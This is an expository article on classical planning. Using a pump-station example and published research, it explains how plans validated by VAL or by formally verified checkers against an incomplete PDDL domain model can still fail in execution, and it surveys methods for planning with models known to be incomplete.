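# Plans that pass checks against a wrong domain model and fail in execution

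## Planning models and what a plan validator checks

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. A program called a planner searches for the sequence using a domain model, which is a formal description of what each available action requires and what it changes. *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning* (McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati, 2017) lists space exploration, machine tool calibration and urban traffic control among the areas where engineers have used planners successfully.

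A planner of this kind works only from the description it receives and has no other access to the machine that will carry out the plan. A plan can therefore be provably correct according to the domain model and still fail in execution, or injure somebody, when the model omits a condition that matters in the world. The explanation starts with classical planning, the simplest form of planning.

### States, actions and goals

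Classical planning simplifies the problem by assuming that only the plan's actions change the world, that every action has a single predictable outcome, and that the planner has complete information about the starting situation.

A state is a set of facts, and a fact is an elementary statement such as "the valve is open". Facts in the set are true; every fact outside it counts as false. An action *a* consists of three such sets. Its preconditions, pre(*a*), must all be true beforehand. Its add effects, add(*a*), become true, and its delete effects, del(*a*), become false. The action is applicable in a state *s* if *s* contains every precondition, in symbols pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the state that follows is

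*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

The formula gives the new state by removing the delete effects from the old state and then adding the add effects. Because removal comes first, a fact in both lists ends up true. A fact in neither list keeps its old value. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) uses the same formula and also allows negative preconditions, which are facts that must be false before the action.

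A planning problem combines a domain model with an initial state *I* and a goal *G*, a set of facts that must be true at the end. A plan ⟨*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ⟩ is valid relative to the model if, starting from *s*₀ = *I*, each action is applicable in the state that the previous actions produce, and the last state contains the goal (*G* ⊆ *s*ₙ). If any action is not applicable, the formula gives no next state and the plan is not valid.

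### A pump station

An example pump station has four facts: valve-open, guard-closed, pump-on and flow. All four are false at the start, so *I* is the empty set, and the goal is {flow}. There are three actions. Open-valve adds valve-open, close-guard adds guard-closed, and neither has preconditions. The third action, start-pump, differs between two models. The real model, M\*, correctly describes what actions require and do in the world, and is usually unknown. In M\*, start-pump requires valve-open and adds pump-on and flow. The planner has a flawed model, M, whose author forgot to require valve-open, so start-pump has the same effects but no preconditions.

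The shortest plan in M is the single step [start-pump]. This step has no preconditions in M, so it can be applied in the empty state, and it produces {pump-on, flow}, which contains the goal. In M\*, the plan fails immediately because start-pump can't be applied while valve-open is false. The longer plan [open-valve, start-pump] works in both models. Its first step produces {valve-open}, and its second produces {valve-open, pump-on, flow}.

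The guard covers a moving belt. The pump runs just as well with the guard open, but the belt can then injure anyone who reaches in. Guard-closed is therefore a safety condition, and water can flow without it.

### How PDDL writes this down

Most planners read their models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and the committee of the first planning competition proposed in 1998 as a common standard. A PDDL task comes in two files. The domain file holds the domain model and stays the same for every problem in an application; the problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The correct start-pump looks like this:

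```
(:action start-pump
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (valve-open)
  :effect (and (pump-on) (flow)))
```

The flawed domain file omits the third line, which gives the action's preconditions. PDDL allows an action without preconditions, so the file still parses without errors.

Real domain files mostly contain action schemas, which are templates with variables in place of particular objects. McCluskey and colleagues print a typical one, LOAD-TRUCK, with three parameters: an object, a truck and a location. Its preconditions are that the truck and the object are both at the location. Its effects delete the fact that the object is at the location and add the fact that it is in the truck. A planner fills in the variables to get concrete actions, one for each suitable combination of object, truck and location, so an omission in the schema affects all of them. LOAD-TRUCK sets no limit on what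 a truck can hold, so it allows a plan to load any number of objects into one truck.

### What VAL does with a plan

A plan validator checks whether a given plan solves a given problem. The best-known one is VAL, which was built for the third International Planning Competition because the planners produced several thousand plans, too many to check by hand (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004, *VAL*). *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (Howey and Long, 2003) presents VAL partly as a way to show developers what a valid plan is, since few people read a full formal semantics (the mathematical definition of what a PDDL file means).

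VAL reads the domain file, the problem file and one or more plans. It first parses them and checks types, so a plan that loads a location into a parcel is rejected at this stage. It then simulates each plan, starting from the initial state in the problem file. For each action, it looks up the preconditions in the domain file and tests whether they hold in the current state. If they do, it removes the delete effects, adds the add effects and moves on to the next action. After the last action, it tests the goal. Howey and colleagues define a plan as valid if every step is executable and the final state satisfies the goal specification. Later versions of PDDL also include actions with durations, and quantities such as battery charge that change continuously while an action runs. To apply the same definition to plans with these features, VAL has to solve differential equations and check that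 a condition holds over a whole interval.

VAL should pass the plan [start-pump] under the flawed pump model, because the action has no precondition to test and its effects produce flow in the final state. Under the correct model, VAL should stop at the first step.

By default, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. In verbose mode it also gives repair advice, which it computes by working out which facts in the current state would have to change for the failed precondition to hold. Howey and colleagues give the example of a large factory machine whose start action has a long, complicated precondition. In one plan the action fails simply because nobody has switched the machine on, and advice to do so would save the human planner from searching for the cause. But VAL can give that advice only because the modeller included "switched on" in the precondition. If that condition is missing, as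 the valve condition is in M, no precondition fails and VAL gives no advice.

The advice is also purely logical. *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, King's College London's web page for the tool, includes an example action for reading a book. Its precondition is that the reader has the book and the book is open, or else that the book is not worth reading. If the reader has a closed book that is worth reading, VAL's advice is to make "book open" true or "worth reading" false. Either change satisfies the precondition, so a person has to supply the knowledge that one normally opens the book.

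*Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2005) describes a larger case, in which VAL checked operations plans for Beagle 2, a small Mars lander with a camera, a microscope and a drill. The domain model had nearly 70 actions. A human planner wrote a five-action plan for examining a rock named "peanuts", and VAL found that the microscope was neither in focus nor in position when the plan called for its images. A seven-action version passed after several rounds of repair. The repairs added an action for finding the focus range and another arm movement, moved the close-up camera image earlier, and delayed the microscope images by about a minute. The same seven actions failed when only the initial state changed, so that the battery started close to its critical minimum. In the early morning the instruments drew more power than the solar panels supplied,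 and the charge dipped below the limit.

VAL's result depends on the supplied starting state as well as on the action descriptions. If the problem file overstates the battery charge of the Beagle 2 lander, a plan that would drain the real battery can pass. Beagle 2 failed on arrival in December 2003, so nobody could compare VAL's results with the lander's actual behaviour.

### Verified validators

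A validator can itself have bugs. The usual argument for using one anyway, repeated in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022), is that checking a plan is simpler than finding one, so the checker can be small enough for people to inspect. VAL falls some way short of that ideal. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) counted 224 lines of VAL's C++ code to define a valid plan, against 50 lines in their own mathematical definition, and they found errors.

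One bug in VAL concerns facts with several arguments. Suppose an action requires P(OA, OB) and the state contains only P(O, AOB). These are different facts, but VAL treated them as the same because their arguments spell the same letters when written together. Abdulaziz and Lammich used this bug to construct incorrect plans that VAL accepted. VAL also crashed on 111 of the competition instances they tried, and it sometimes rejected a valid plan that contained an action without preconditions. They reported the bugs, so later versions may not have them.

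Their own validator comes with a machine-checked proof. They wrote down the meaning of a fragment of PDDL in Isabelle/HOL, a program for constructing and checking mathematical proofs, then wrote an efficient checker and proved that it agrees with the definition. For a problem *P* and a plan π, the theorem is:

check_plan(*P*, π) succeeds if and only if *P* is well formed and π is valid for *P*

As far as Abdulaziz and Lammich knew, this was the first formally verified plan validator, and it ran about as fast as VAL. The proof does not cover the parser or the command-line interface, and a user still has to trust Isabelle and accept that the definition captures what PDDL is supposed to mean. To support the definition, they proved several "sanity checks" about it, including that it agrees with an older account of plan execution by the logician Vladimir Lifschitz. Their *AI Planning Languages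 Semantics* (2020) also includes verified checkers for a second planning language, and the 2022 work extended the approach to actions with durations.

The *P* in the theorem contains the domain model. "Well formed" means, for instance, that no two actions share a name, that the file declares every predicate it uses, and that the types fit. The flawed pump model meets all of these conditions, so the proof guarantees that a verified validator will accept [start-pump] for it. The buggy VAL of 2018 might have done better by accidentally rejecting the plan, since start-pump has no preconditions in M and VAL sometimes rejected valid plans containing such actions. Verification removes bugs like this from the checker, even when they would happen to hide an error in the model.

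### Validity as a relation

Strictly speaking, then, no plan is valid on its own. Validity is a relation between a plan and a model (with its initial state and goal), and the pump station's two plans stand in it differently:

| Plan | Relative to M (flawed) | Relative to M\* (real) |
|---|---|---|
| [start-pump] | valid | not valid: valve-open is false |
| [open-valve, start-pump] | valid | valid |

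A validator cannot determine from M, the initial state, the goal and the plan alone whether M lacks a precondition. For example, an engineer might supply the same file M for two pump stations. At the first, pressure from the pump pushes the valve open, so start-pump really has no preconditions. At the second, somebody has to open the valve beforehand. The validator receives identical input for both stations, so it must return the same answer, yet the plan [start-pump] works at the first and fails at the second. More computing power or a better proof would not help, because the input doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the stations. A program might still flag an action without preconditions as unusual, which could be a useful hint, but at the first station it would be a false alarm.

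In *LOGIV*, Lu, Xie and colleagues (2026) run VAL on every plan before a robot begins to act. They state that validation establishes that a plan is consistent with the symbolic model and the supplied state, but does not guarantee accurate perception or physical success. In their three real-robot tasks, 17 of 30 trials succeeded, and the other 13 failed even though VAL had passed their plans. These failures should not all be attributed to missing preconditions, because the robots also had to see correctly and move precisely. One task required pushing a network connector into its port with millimetre accuracy.

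Finding the missing valve takes knowledge from outside the model. One source is a test plan whose real outcome is already known. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher use positive test plans, which must succeed, and negative ones, which must fail at a stated step. If an operator has tried [start-pump] and recorded that it fails at step one, the record contradicts M and reveals the error. Another source is an engineer's question about the model. Cimatti, Micheli and Roveri, in *Validating Domains and Plans for Temporal Planning*, separate plan validation from domain validation, in which a modeller tests whether the model has the properties it should. They mention forgotten necessary conditions as a common modelling error. For the pump station, someone would have to think to ask whether water can flow while the valve is shut. In M it can, which anyone who knows the station would recognise as wrong.

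McCluskey and colleagues treat the domain model as a formal specification of part of an application's requirements. They note that those requirements may be in informal documents or in the minds of domain experts. For example, every operator at a station may know to open a certain valve first, though nobody has ever written this down. At a 2016 competition for building domain models, most teams used a text editor and no specialised tools.

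## How a wrong model approves a plan that fails

Some errors in a domain model make a planner miss plans that would work, which wastes effort or leaves a problem unsolved. Others make a validator accept plans that fail in execution, as the missing valve-open precondition did at the pump station.

### Permissive and restrictive errors

Each action in the model has three lists: preconditions, add effects and delete effects. A modeller can leave an entry out of any of them or include one that doesn't belong. The model may also have no term for some fact, so no list can include it. An error is permissive if it lets the model accept plans that fail in execution, and restrictive if it makes the model reject plans that would work.

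| Error in M | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted precondition | start-pump does not require valve-open | permissive |
| Superfluous precondition | open-valve requires pump-on | restrictive |
| Missing add effect | start-pump does not add flow | restrictive |
| Invented add effect | close-guard adds valve-open | permissive |
| Missing delete effect | putting an object down does not delete "holding the object" | permissive |
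| Invented delete effect | open-valve deletes guard-closed | restrictive |
| No word for a fact | the domain file has no fact valve-open | permissive |

The last column holds for domains where preconditions and goals only require facts to be true. In such a domain, extra true facts never block an action or prevent a goal from being met. Omitting a precondition makes an action applicable in more states, and inventing an add effect or forgetting a delete effect leaves more facts true afterwards. These errors can therefore add valid plans but never remove any, whereas the restrictive errors can only remove them.

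Planning programs deliberately use permissive models to guide their search. *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark that tests language models on planning, describes two such relaxations, one that ignores every delete effect and one that ignores every precondition. A plan that is correct in the original model is also correct in the relaxed ones, but a plan that is correct in a relaxed model may be incorrect in the original. A modeller who forgets a precondition relaxes the model by accident, and there is no complete model to check the plan against.

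The harm from a missing add effect depends on whether the planner needs that effect to solve the problem. Gil (1994) gives two examples from a robot domain in *Learning by Experimentation*. If the model of the action for opening a door omits the effect that the door is open, the planner cannot solve any problem that requires opening a door. In the second example, the robot must get rid of a key and leave it next to a box. Putting the key down beside the box achieves both goals, but the model omits the effect that the key is next to the box, so the planner adds an unnecessary push.

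A fact missing from the domain file is harder to fix than an entry missing from one action. If the file has no fact valve-open, editing start-pump is not enough. Someone also has to add the fact, record which actions change it and give its starting value in every problem file.

Attempts to remove permissive errors can introduce restrictive ones. *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* (2018) discusses tools that search a domain model for any action sequence that breaks a safety property. In its oven example, one such sequence consists only of starting the oven. This doesn't reach the goal, and no plan that reaches the goal starts this way. No planner would return the sequence for that goal, so a designer who blocks it may restrict the model unnecessarily.

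### When one error acts both ways

Once preconditions can require a fact to be false, the same model error can be permissive for one plan and restrictive for another. Suppose the pump is running and the station has three more actions. Stop-pump deletes pump-on, take-sample requires pump-on to be true, and service-filter requires it to be false. If M omits the delete effect of stop-pump, it accepts [stop-pump, take-sample], which fails because the pump has stopped. It also rejects [stop-pump, service-filter], which would work.

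Omitting a precondition of any kind never makes an action harder to apply, so it can only make the model more permissive. Only errors in the effects can make the model either too permissive or too strict.

### Counting the errors

Researchers who compare a model with the real one count two kinds of mistake about when an action can be applied. In a false positive, the model allows an action that the world doesn't, and in a false negative, the model rules out an action that the world allows. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) summarises these mistakes as precision, which false positives lower, and recall, which false negatives lower.

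At the pump station, the valve and the guard can be in four combinations. The flawed M allows start-pump in all four, but it works in only the two with an open valve, so precision is 50% and recall is 100%. A model that requires both valve-open and guard-closed allows start-pump in one combination. Its precision is 100% and its recall 50%. (An engineer may want the second restriction anyway, because of the moving belt.)

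Precision and recall mean almost the reverse when they describe the text of a model. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) also measures "syntactic" precision and recall, which compare the written lists of preconditions. A superfluous precondition lowers syntactic precision, and an omitted one lowers syntactic recall. The paper notes that a superfluous precondition does not necessarily hinder the action, since the required fact may always be true when the action is needed. Readers therefore cannot infer much about permissive errors from a high precision score unless they know which measure it is.

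### When the failure shows

An omitted precondition often becomes apparent immediately. Gil describes a door-opening action that omits the precondition that the door is unlocked, so the planner does not take the lock into account. If the door happens to be unlocked, it opens and nobody notices the error, but if it is locked, the action has no effect.

Sometimes the action runs but gives the wrong result. *Planning Experiments* (Gil, 1996) describes a grinding machine whose model omits the need for cutting fluid, which absorbs the heat of friction. Without fluid the machine still grinds, but it leaves a rough surface where the model predicts a smooth one. All the earlier runs had succeeded because the machine happened to contain fluid, so their success was no evidence that the model was complete.

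A missing delete effect can stay hidden for many steps. In Gil's robot domain, one flawed action puts an object down without deleting the fact that the robot holds it. When the robot executes this action, the arm is empty and the object lies where it should, as predicted. Suppose the object is a key and the plan later uses it to unlock a door. The plan is valid in M, where the robot still holds the key, but the real robot reaches the door without it. M's state contains both "arm empty" and "holding the key", but a validator that tests only the listed preconditions and the goal does not check for that contradiction.

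The step that fails may therefore be described correctly in the model. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) makes this point about error messages from plan validation. When an action is inapplicable, its own precondition may be wrong, or an earlier action may be missing an effect. When every action is applicable but the goal is unmet, the error is more likely to be in the effects.

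Other failures go undetected because the plan still reaches its goal. With the guard open, the belt could injure somebody while [open-valve, start-pump] succeeds, and validation against M\* would approve the plan too.

### When validity carries over to the world

There is an exact condition under which a plan's validity in M guarantees that it works in M\*. Write *a*_M(*s*) for the state that M predicts after action *a* in state *s*, and pre_M(*a*) for the preconditions that M lists. The condition, for every state *s* and every action *a*, is:

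if pre_M(*a*) ⊆ *s*, then pre_M\*(*a*) ⊆ *s* and *a*_M(*s*) = *a*_M\*(*s*)

Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, call M a safe action model if, whenever M allows an action, the real model M\* also allows it and gives the same next state. "Safe" here means that actions execute as predicted, so a safe model can still approve starting the pump with the guard open. Aineto and Scala call the same property soundness. They define M as sound if every transition of M is also a transition of M\*, where a transition is a triple of a state, an action and the next state.

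**Claim.** If M meets the condition, then for any initial state *I* and goal *G*, every plan valid in M is also valid in M\*.

**Proof.** Let the plan be ⟨*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ⟩. We show by induction on the number of steps taken that both models are in the same state after each step.

- At the start, both models are in state *I*.
- Suppose both are in the same state *s* after *i* steps, with *i* < *n*. The plan is valid in M, so M allows *a*ᵢ₊₁ in *s*. By the condition, M\* allows it as well and produces the same next state. Both models therefore agree after *i* + 1 steps.
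- After *n* steps, the two final states are identical. The final state in M contains *G*, so the final state in M\* does too. ∎

The first line of the proof holds only if the initial state in the problem file is correct, and the induction relies on the assumptions of classical planning.

The condition is also necessary if the guarantee must cover every starting state and every goal, including goals that require a fact to be false. If M allows an action in a state where M\* does not, the plan consisting of that one action, with an empty goal, is valid in M but fails in the world. If both allow the action but M predicts a different next state, the same plan is valid in M when the goal is the full state M predicts, but it does not reach that goal in the world. In a domain with only positive preconditions and goals, the condition is stricter than necessary, because every plan accepted by a model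 with only restrictive errors still works, even though the model may predict too few true facts.

If the model M lacks a fact, one state in M stands for several states of the world, and the condition has to hold in all of them. A model of the pump station without the fact valve-open can't distinguish an open valve from a closed one, so it can meet the condition only by never allowing start-pump.

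A model can also meet the condition but be useless. Aineto and Scala describe an extreme case in which each action requires every fact to be both true and false. No action can ever be applied, so the model contains no false transitions. Some learning algorithms guarantee the condition with less restrictive models, but these may also reject plans that would work.

Completeness is the converse of soundness and means that every transition of M\* is also a transition of M. A complete model accepts every plan that works, but it may also accept many that don't. The flawed pump model is complete because its only error is a missing requirement. If an exhaustive search of the model finds no plan for a goal, then no plan exists in the real station either, but a plan that the search does find may still fail there.

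A plan may work even though the model violates the condition elsewhere. For example, [open-valve, start-pump] works despite the flaw in M because the first step opens the valve before the second needs it open. In *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, Garland and Lesh (2002) assume that the model may omit preconditions and effects but states nothing false, and they let the modeller declare parts of it complete. They prove that a plan succeeds if these declarations rule out every hidden precondition and effect that could make the plan fail.

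### Why the cheapest plan tends to use the omission

Many planners look for an optimal plan, meaning one with the fewest actions or the lowest total action cost. Since the flawed pump model M only drops a requirement, every plan that works in M\* is also valid in M, so the minimum cost in M is no higher than in M\*. If it is strictly lower, every optimal plan for M fails in the world, because otherwise M\* would have a plan with the same lower cost. At the pump station, where each action costs 1, the minimum cost is 1 in M and 2 in M\*, so a planner that finds an optimal plan for M is certain to return one that fails.

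An omission can also lead the planner to reject a route that works. Suppose the station has a correctly described backup pump, and connecting its power and starting it cost 1 each. Opening the main valve is a slow manual job that costs 5. In the real model, the main route costs 6 and the backup route costs 2, so the backup is the better choice. In M, the omission reduces the main route to start-pump alone, which costs 1. Because the search favours lower costs, the planner chooses the main pump with its valve shut.

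Garland and Lesh note that most planners without an explicit cost measure still implicitly prefer the shortest plan. They also describe plans with a step that looks unnecessary in the model but restores a condition that an earlier action may have destroyed. The step protects the plan if the model omits that delete effect, but a planner that minimises cost would leave it out.

Experiments by Garland and Lesh suggest that a few omissions from a planner's model can ruin many of its plans. They first made small changes to the example domains that came with the Fast Forward planner, so that its model differed slightly from the true one. Often almost none of the resulting plans worked. They thought this was unrealistic and attributed it to how highly crafted the domains were, so they switched to artificial problems in which 65% to 85% of the plans succeeded.

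Gil removed preconditions at random from a large model of machining metal parts and tested it on sets of 20 problems. With 10% of the preconditions missing, an average of about 5 of the 20 plans ran successfully. With 30% missing, about 1 did. Actions in this domain have eight preconditions on average. If each precondition has a 10% chance of being dropped, an action with eight keeps them all only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸), so even a short plan will probably contain an incomplete action. Neither study separates the effect of preferring low-cost plans from the effect of long plans having more chances to fail, so the argument about that preference rests on the logic above and not on these numbers.

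An omitted precondition does no harm when it holds anyway. [start-pump] works every time if the operators never close the valve, or if another listed precondition can only hold when the valve is open. A plan may also achieve the missing condition for some other reason, but then the order matters. With the goal {flow, valve-open}, the two-step plans [open-valve, start-pump] and [start-pump, open-valve] are both valid in M, but only the first works. An omission in an action that the planner doesn't choose has no effect until a change in the goals or action costs leads the planner to use that action.

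Counting how many problems a planner can solve with a model will not expose omissions that make the model too permissive, because these make problems easier to solve. *STRIPS Action Discovery* (2020) reports learned models that solved all 30 validation problems, but acknowledges that they may allow transitions an expert's model forbids.

### Why complete lists are hard to write

Two old problems in artificial intelligence explain why a modeller is likely to leave something out. The first, the frame problem, concerns what an action leaves unchanged. Garland and Lesh trace it to a 1969 paper by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. Starting the pump doesn't open the guard or close the valve, and a purely logical description would have to include both facts. With *n* actions and *m* facts, this can take about *n* × *m* statements. Three actions and four facts need at most 12, but 70 actions and 1,000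 facts could need 70,000.

In PDDL, facts that an action doesn't mention keep their values, so the modeller doesn't have to list everything the action leaves unchanged. This default is sensible because most actions change very little, but it also means that each forgotten effect leaves a false fact in the model. For example, if the modeller forgets to specify that putting down a key means no longer holding it, the robot still holds the key in the model after putting it down.

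The qualification problem is that however long the list of an action's requirements becomes, someone can think of another. McCarthy's example in *Circumscription* is crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. McCarthy imagines giving a river-crossing puzzle to someone who objects to the solution because the boat might leak, and then because a sea monster might swallow it.

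An action usually has few effects, so a model can handle the frame problem by listing them and assuming that nothing else changes. The list of conditions that could stop an action has no natural end, but PDDL treats the written preconditions as complete. Gil observed that people who write planning models often forget unusual preconditions and side effects.

Even the preconditions that a modeller can name may be impractical to check. Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, discusses a standard example in which a car will not start with a potato in its tail pipe. If "no potato in the tail pipe" were a strict precondition, the driver would have to check the pipe before every journey, and someone could still block it while the driver walked round to the door. A model with hundreds of such preconditions would leave out fewer dangers, but a planner could seldom establish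 that they all held.

Default reasoning can keep the list short by assuming that an action will work unless something is known to prevent it. McCarthy's version, circumscription, starts from the rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. It then assumes that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the known facts. If nothing implies a leak, the boat counts as usable, but that conclusion no longer follows if somebody later reports one. In ordinary logic, by contrast, a new premise never cancels an old conclusion.

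McCarthy objects to giving each obstacle a small probability because people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they have thought of bridges or sea monsters, let alone how likely these are. The objection is strongest for obstacles that nobody has listed, and weaker when a modeller can already name a doubtful precondition and estimate how likely it is to be real.

The obvious default is to assume as few abnormal failures as possible, but this rule doesn't always single out the sensible outcome. In Thielscher's example, somebody puts a potato in the tail pipe and then tries to start the engine. Either the potato goes in and the engine fails to start, or putting the potato in mysteriously fails and the engine starts. The first outcome is the common-sense one, but each involves one failure, so the rule doesn't distinguish between them. Thielscher's solution is to treat "this action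 is blocked" as a fact like any other, which is false at the start by default and changes only when an action changes it. Nothing has blocked putting the potato in, so that action succeeds and causes the attempt to start the engine to fail.

McCarthy says that conclusions reached by default reasoning are conjectures, correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. Suppose the pump model includes the rule that a shut valve prevents the pump from starting, but the problem file doesn't specify whether the valve is open. Default reasoning lets the planner assume that it is open, and withdraw the assumption if the pump doesn't start. But if the model contains no link between valve and pump, the planner can't infer that a shut valve is an obstacle, and it still returns [start-pump]. Thielscher calls a failure that no known cause can explain "miraculous", and takes it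 as a sign that the reasoner has only partial knowledge of the world.

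## Planning with models known to be incomplete

A modeller who cannot list every condition may still know roughly where the gaps are. Research on model-lite planning tries to produce useful plans from incomplete models. Kambhampati (2007), in *Model-Lite Planning for the Web Age Masses*, argued that planning researchers had concentrated on finding plans efficiently from complete models, while in many applications the first bottleneck is getting any model, complete or not, and the modelling work makes planning technology unusable. He called for planners that require less modelling work, even if they can do less.

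### Whether to finish the model first

By around 2010, planners had become fast at search. In *Model-Lite Planning for Autonomy in the presence of Humans*, Kambhampati recalls that planners once took minutes to find plans of six to ten actions, and says that they later found plans of 100 actions in seconds. That speed does not help someone who has no model to give the planner.

Kambhampati (2011), in *Planning of Planning*, calls a model incomplete if it contains too little knowledge to verify that a plan is correct or optimal. A model may lack just a couple of preconditions, or it may record only the types of each action's inputs and outputs. With a very shallow model, he suggests, a program can point out mistakes in a person's plan without certifying that the plan is right. This works when the model's only flaws are missing preconditions, because a plan that fails the model's checks would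 then also fail in execution, although a plan that passes them might fail too.

Kambhampati argues that waiting for a complete model, whether learned from data or written by a person, is often not feasible, and that the model may never become complete. A planner then has to use the incomplete model while learning continues. A complete and correct model would still be better, because it restores the guarantee that valid plans work, and Garland and Lesh found that small omissions from carefully crafted domains could ruin almost every plan.

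In his 2011 lecture, Kambhampati says he is not arguing against detailed models, and that nobody should push NASA to send a rover to Mars without the best model it can get. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how serious a failed plan would be. A traveller whose itinerary fails can usually make another one, but the operators of a planetary lander may get only one attempt.

### Finding the risks in a plan

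In 2002, Garland and Lesh described how to compare plans under a model that may be incomplete but contains nothing false. Their framework uses generous execution semantics, in which an action whose preconditions are false leaves the state unchanged and the plan continues. Under strict execution semantics, the plan fails at the first such action.

A modeller can declare parts of the model complete in several ways. DoesNotRelyOn(*a*, *x*) means that action *a* does not require fact *x* to be true or to be false. DoesNotMakeTrue(*a*, *x*) and DoesNotMakeFalse(*a*, *x*) rule out hidden effects on *x*. CompletePreconditions(*a*) is shorthand for declaring that *a* has no preconditions beyond those listed. For the pump station, an engineer could declare DoesNotRelyOn(start-pump, guard-closed), because the pump runs with the guard open.

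Garland and Lesh define four types of risk:

| Risk | What could go wrong | Pump station example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible clobbering | An unlisted effect destroys a fact that a later action or the goal needs | Closing the guard knocks the valve shut |
| Open precondition | An unlisted precondition is false when the action's turn comes | Start-pump needs an open valve |
| False precondition | A listed precondition is false at that point, according to M | The plan starts a pump that has no power in M |
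| Hypothesised effect | The plan needs an effect that M does not list | The plan relies on close-guard to switch on the power |

Plans that are valid in M can still fail because of possible clobberings or open preconditions. Plans with false preconditions or hypothesised effects would fail if M were complete, but might work because M omits something helpful. Garland and Lesh consider this second kind of plan only when no plan is valid in M, and they note that doing nothing may be better if success is unlikely.

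Their algorithm FINDRISKS takes a plan that is valid in M, so it has to look only for possible clobberings and open preconditions. It works backwards from the last action and keeps a set of facts that the rest of the plan needs. At the start, this set is the goal. At each action, FINDRISKS

1. removes the facts that this action supplies from the set;
2. records a possible clobbering for each fact still in the set, unless the modeller has declared that the action does not make that fact false;
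3. records an open precondition, unless the modeller has declared the action's preconditions complete;
4. adds the action's listed preconditions to the set.

This takes O(*nm*) time for a plan with *n* actions and a model with *m* literals (facts and their negations). Deciding for certain whether the plan will succeed is much harder, because it requires reasoning about every state that hidden effects could produce, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the plan.

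An example from Garland and Lesh shows how the order of actions affects risk. The fact *p* is true at the start, and the goal is {*q*, *r*}. Action *a*₁ requires *p* and adds *r*, while *a*₂ has no listed preconditions and adds *q*. Both orders are valid in M, and both have two open-precondition risks, one for each action. In [*a*₁, *a*₂], the only possible clobbering is that *a*₂ deletes *r*. In [*a*₂, *a*₁] there are two, because *a*₁ might delete *q* and *a*₂ might delete *p* before *a*₁ can use it. The first order has three risks and the second has four, so the method ranks the first higher, which means running *a*₁ while *p* still holds. Declarations that remove risks from [*a*₂, *a*₁] can reverse this ranking.

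### What the risks prove

Garland and Lesh's first theorem is that a plan cannot fail if it is valid in M and has no risks. The first action runs because M lists all of its preconditions, as there is no open-precondition risk, and they all hold in the starting state. The second action could fail only if the first made a precondition of the second false. FINDRISKS would have recorded this as a possible clobbering if M lists that precondition, or as an open precondition if M does not. The plan has neither risk, so the second action also runs. The same argument applies to each later action and to the goal, which Garland and Lesh treat as a final action whose preconditions are the goal facts.

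The theorem's conditions are hard for a modeller to meet. An action always has an open-precondition risk unless its preconditions are declared complete, so every action in a risk-free plan needs that declaration. The declarations must also be true. A modeller who forgot that start-pump needs an open valve might well declare its preconditions complete, and then the plan [start-pump] would have no risks and still fail.

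The second theorem concerns critical risks, which affect conditions that have only one source in the plan. A goal fact is vulnerable if it has exactly one source, either an action or the starting state. A precondition is vulnerable if it has exactly one source and the action that needs it establishes another vulnerable condition. An open-precondition risk is critical when the action at risk establishes a vulnerable condition. A possible clobbering is critical when the threatened fact is vulnerable and the clobbering action would run according to M.

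If a plan has a critical risk, it fails in at least one model consistent with M and all the declarations, and the proof constructs such a model. For a critical open precondition, the proof gives the action a hidden precondition that is false when the action is executed. The action then does nothing, and no other step supplies the vulnerable condition. For a critical clobbering, the proof adds the harmful effect to the action. A critical risk therefore shows that failure is possible, but not that it is likely. Neither theorem covers a plan whose risks are all non-critical.

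### Fewer risks and more success

In most pairs of plans, both plans have some risks, so Garland and Lesh also propose rules for choosing between them. The most cautious rule is to choose a plan without risks over one with a critical risk, and a planner can reserve it for breaking ties between otherwise equally good plans. Broader rules are to choose the plan whose risks are a subset of the other's, or the one with the lower weighted number of risks.

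The broader rules can rank the wrong plan first. At the pump station, with no declarations, the plan [start-pump] has one risk, that start-pump might have an unlisted precondition. The plan [open-valve, start-pump] has that risk and a second one, because open-valve might have an unlisted precondition too. Both the subset rule and the weighted count therefore rank [start-pump] first, and it fails. Opening the valve would have satisfied the hidden precondition, but the risk count doesn't include that benefit.

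Garland and Lesh describe another way a plan can fail even though a plan with all the same risks and more succeeds. Suppose both plans contain an action that really does delete a needed fact. If only the riskier plan has a later action that restores the fact through another hidden effect, only that plan can recover. They think such lucky corrections are rarer than uncorrected damage, so having fewer possible deletions of needed facts should help on average.

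Two experiments tested this on the artificial problems mentioned earlier. Each problem had a model for planning and a fuller one for checking whether the plans worked. In the first experiment, every plan had to use the same seven actions once each, so only their order varied. In the second, every plan had ten steps, with a choice of two actions at each step.

| | Action order | Choice of actions |
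|---|---|---|
| Plans generated | 195,254 | 341,469 |
| Average number of risks | 49.4 | 72.0 |
| Success, all plans | 76.7% | 74.7% |
| Success, half with the fewest risks | 83.1% | 79.8% |
| Success, tenth with the fewest risks | 87.6% | 85.4% |

Choosing a plan from the 10% with the fewest risks cut the failure rate from 23.3% to 12.4% in the first experiment and from 25.3% to 14.6% in the second. Garland and Lesh estimate that even generating two plans and choosing the one with fewer risks raises the chance of success from roughly 75% to 80%.

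These gains probably come from counting possible clobberings. Within each experiment, all plans had the same number of actions, so without declarations they also had the same number of open-precondition risks. The experiments therefore give little evidence that counting risks can identify a plan that avoids a missing precondition. Garland and Lesh also hid preconditions and delete effects at random, whereas Gil observed that people tend to forget unusual ones.

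### Listing what might be true

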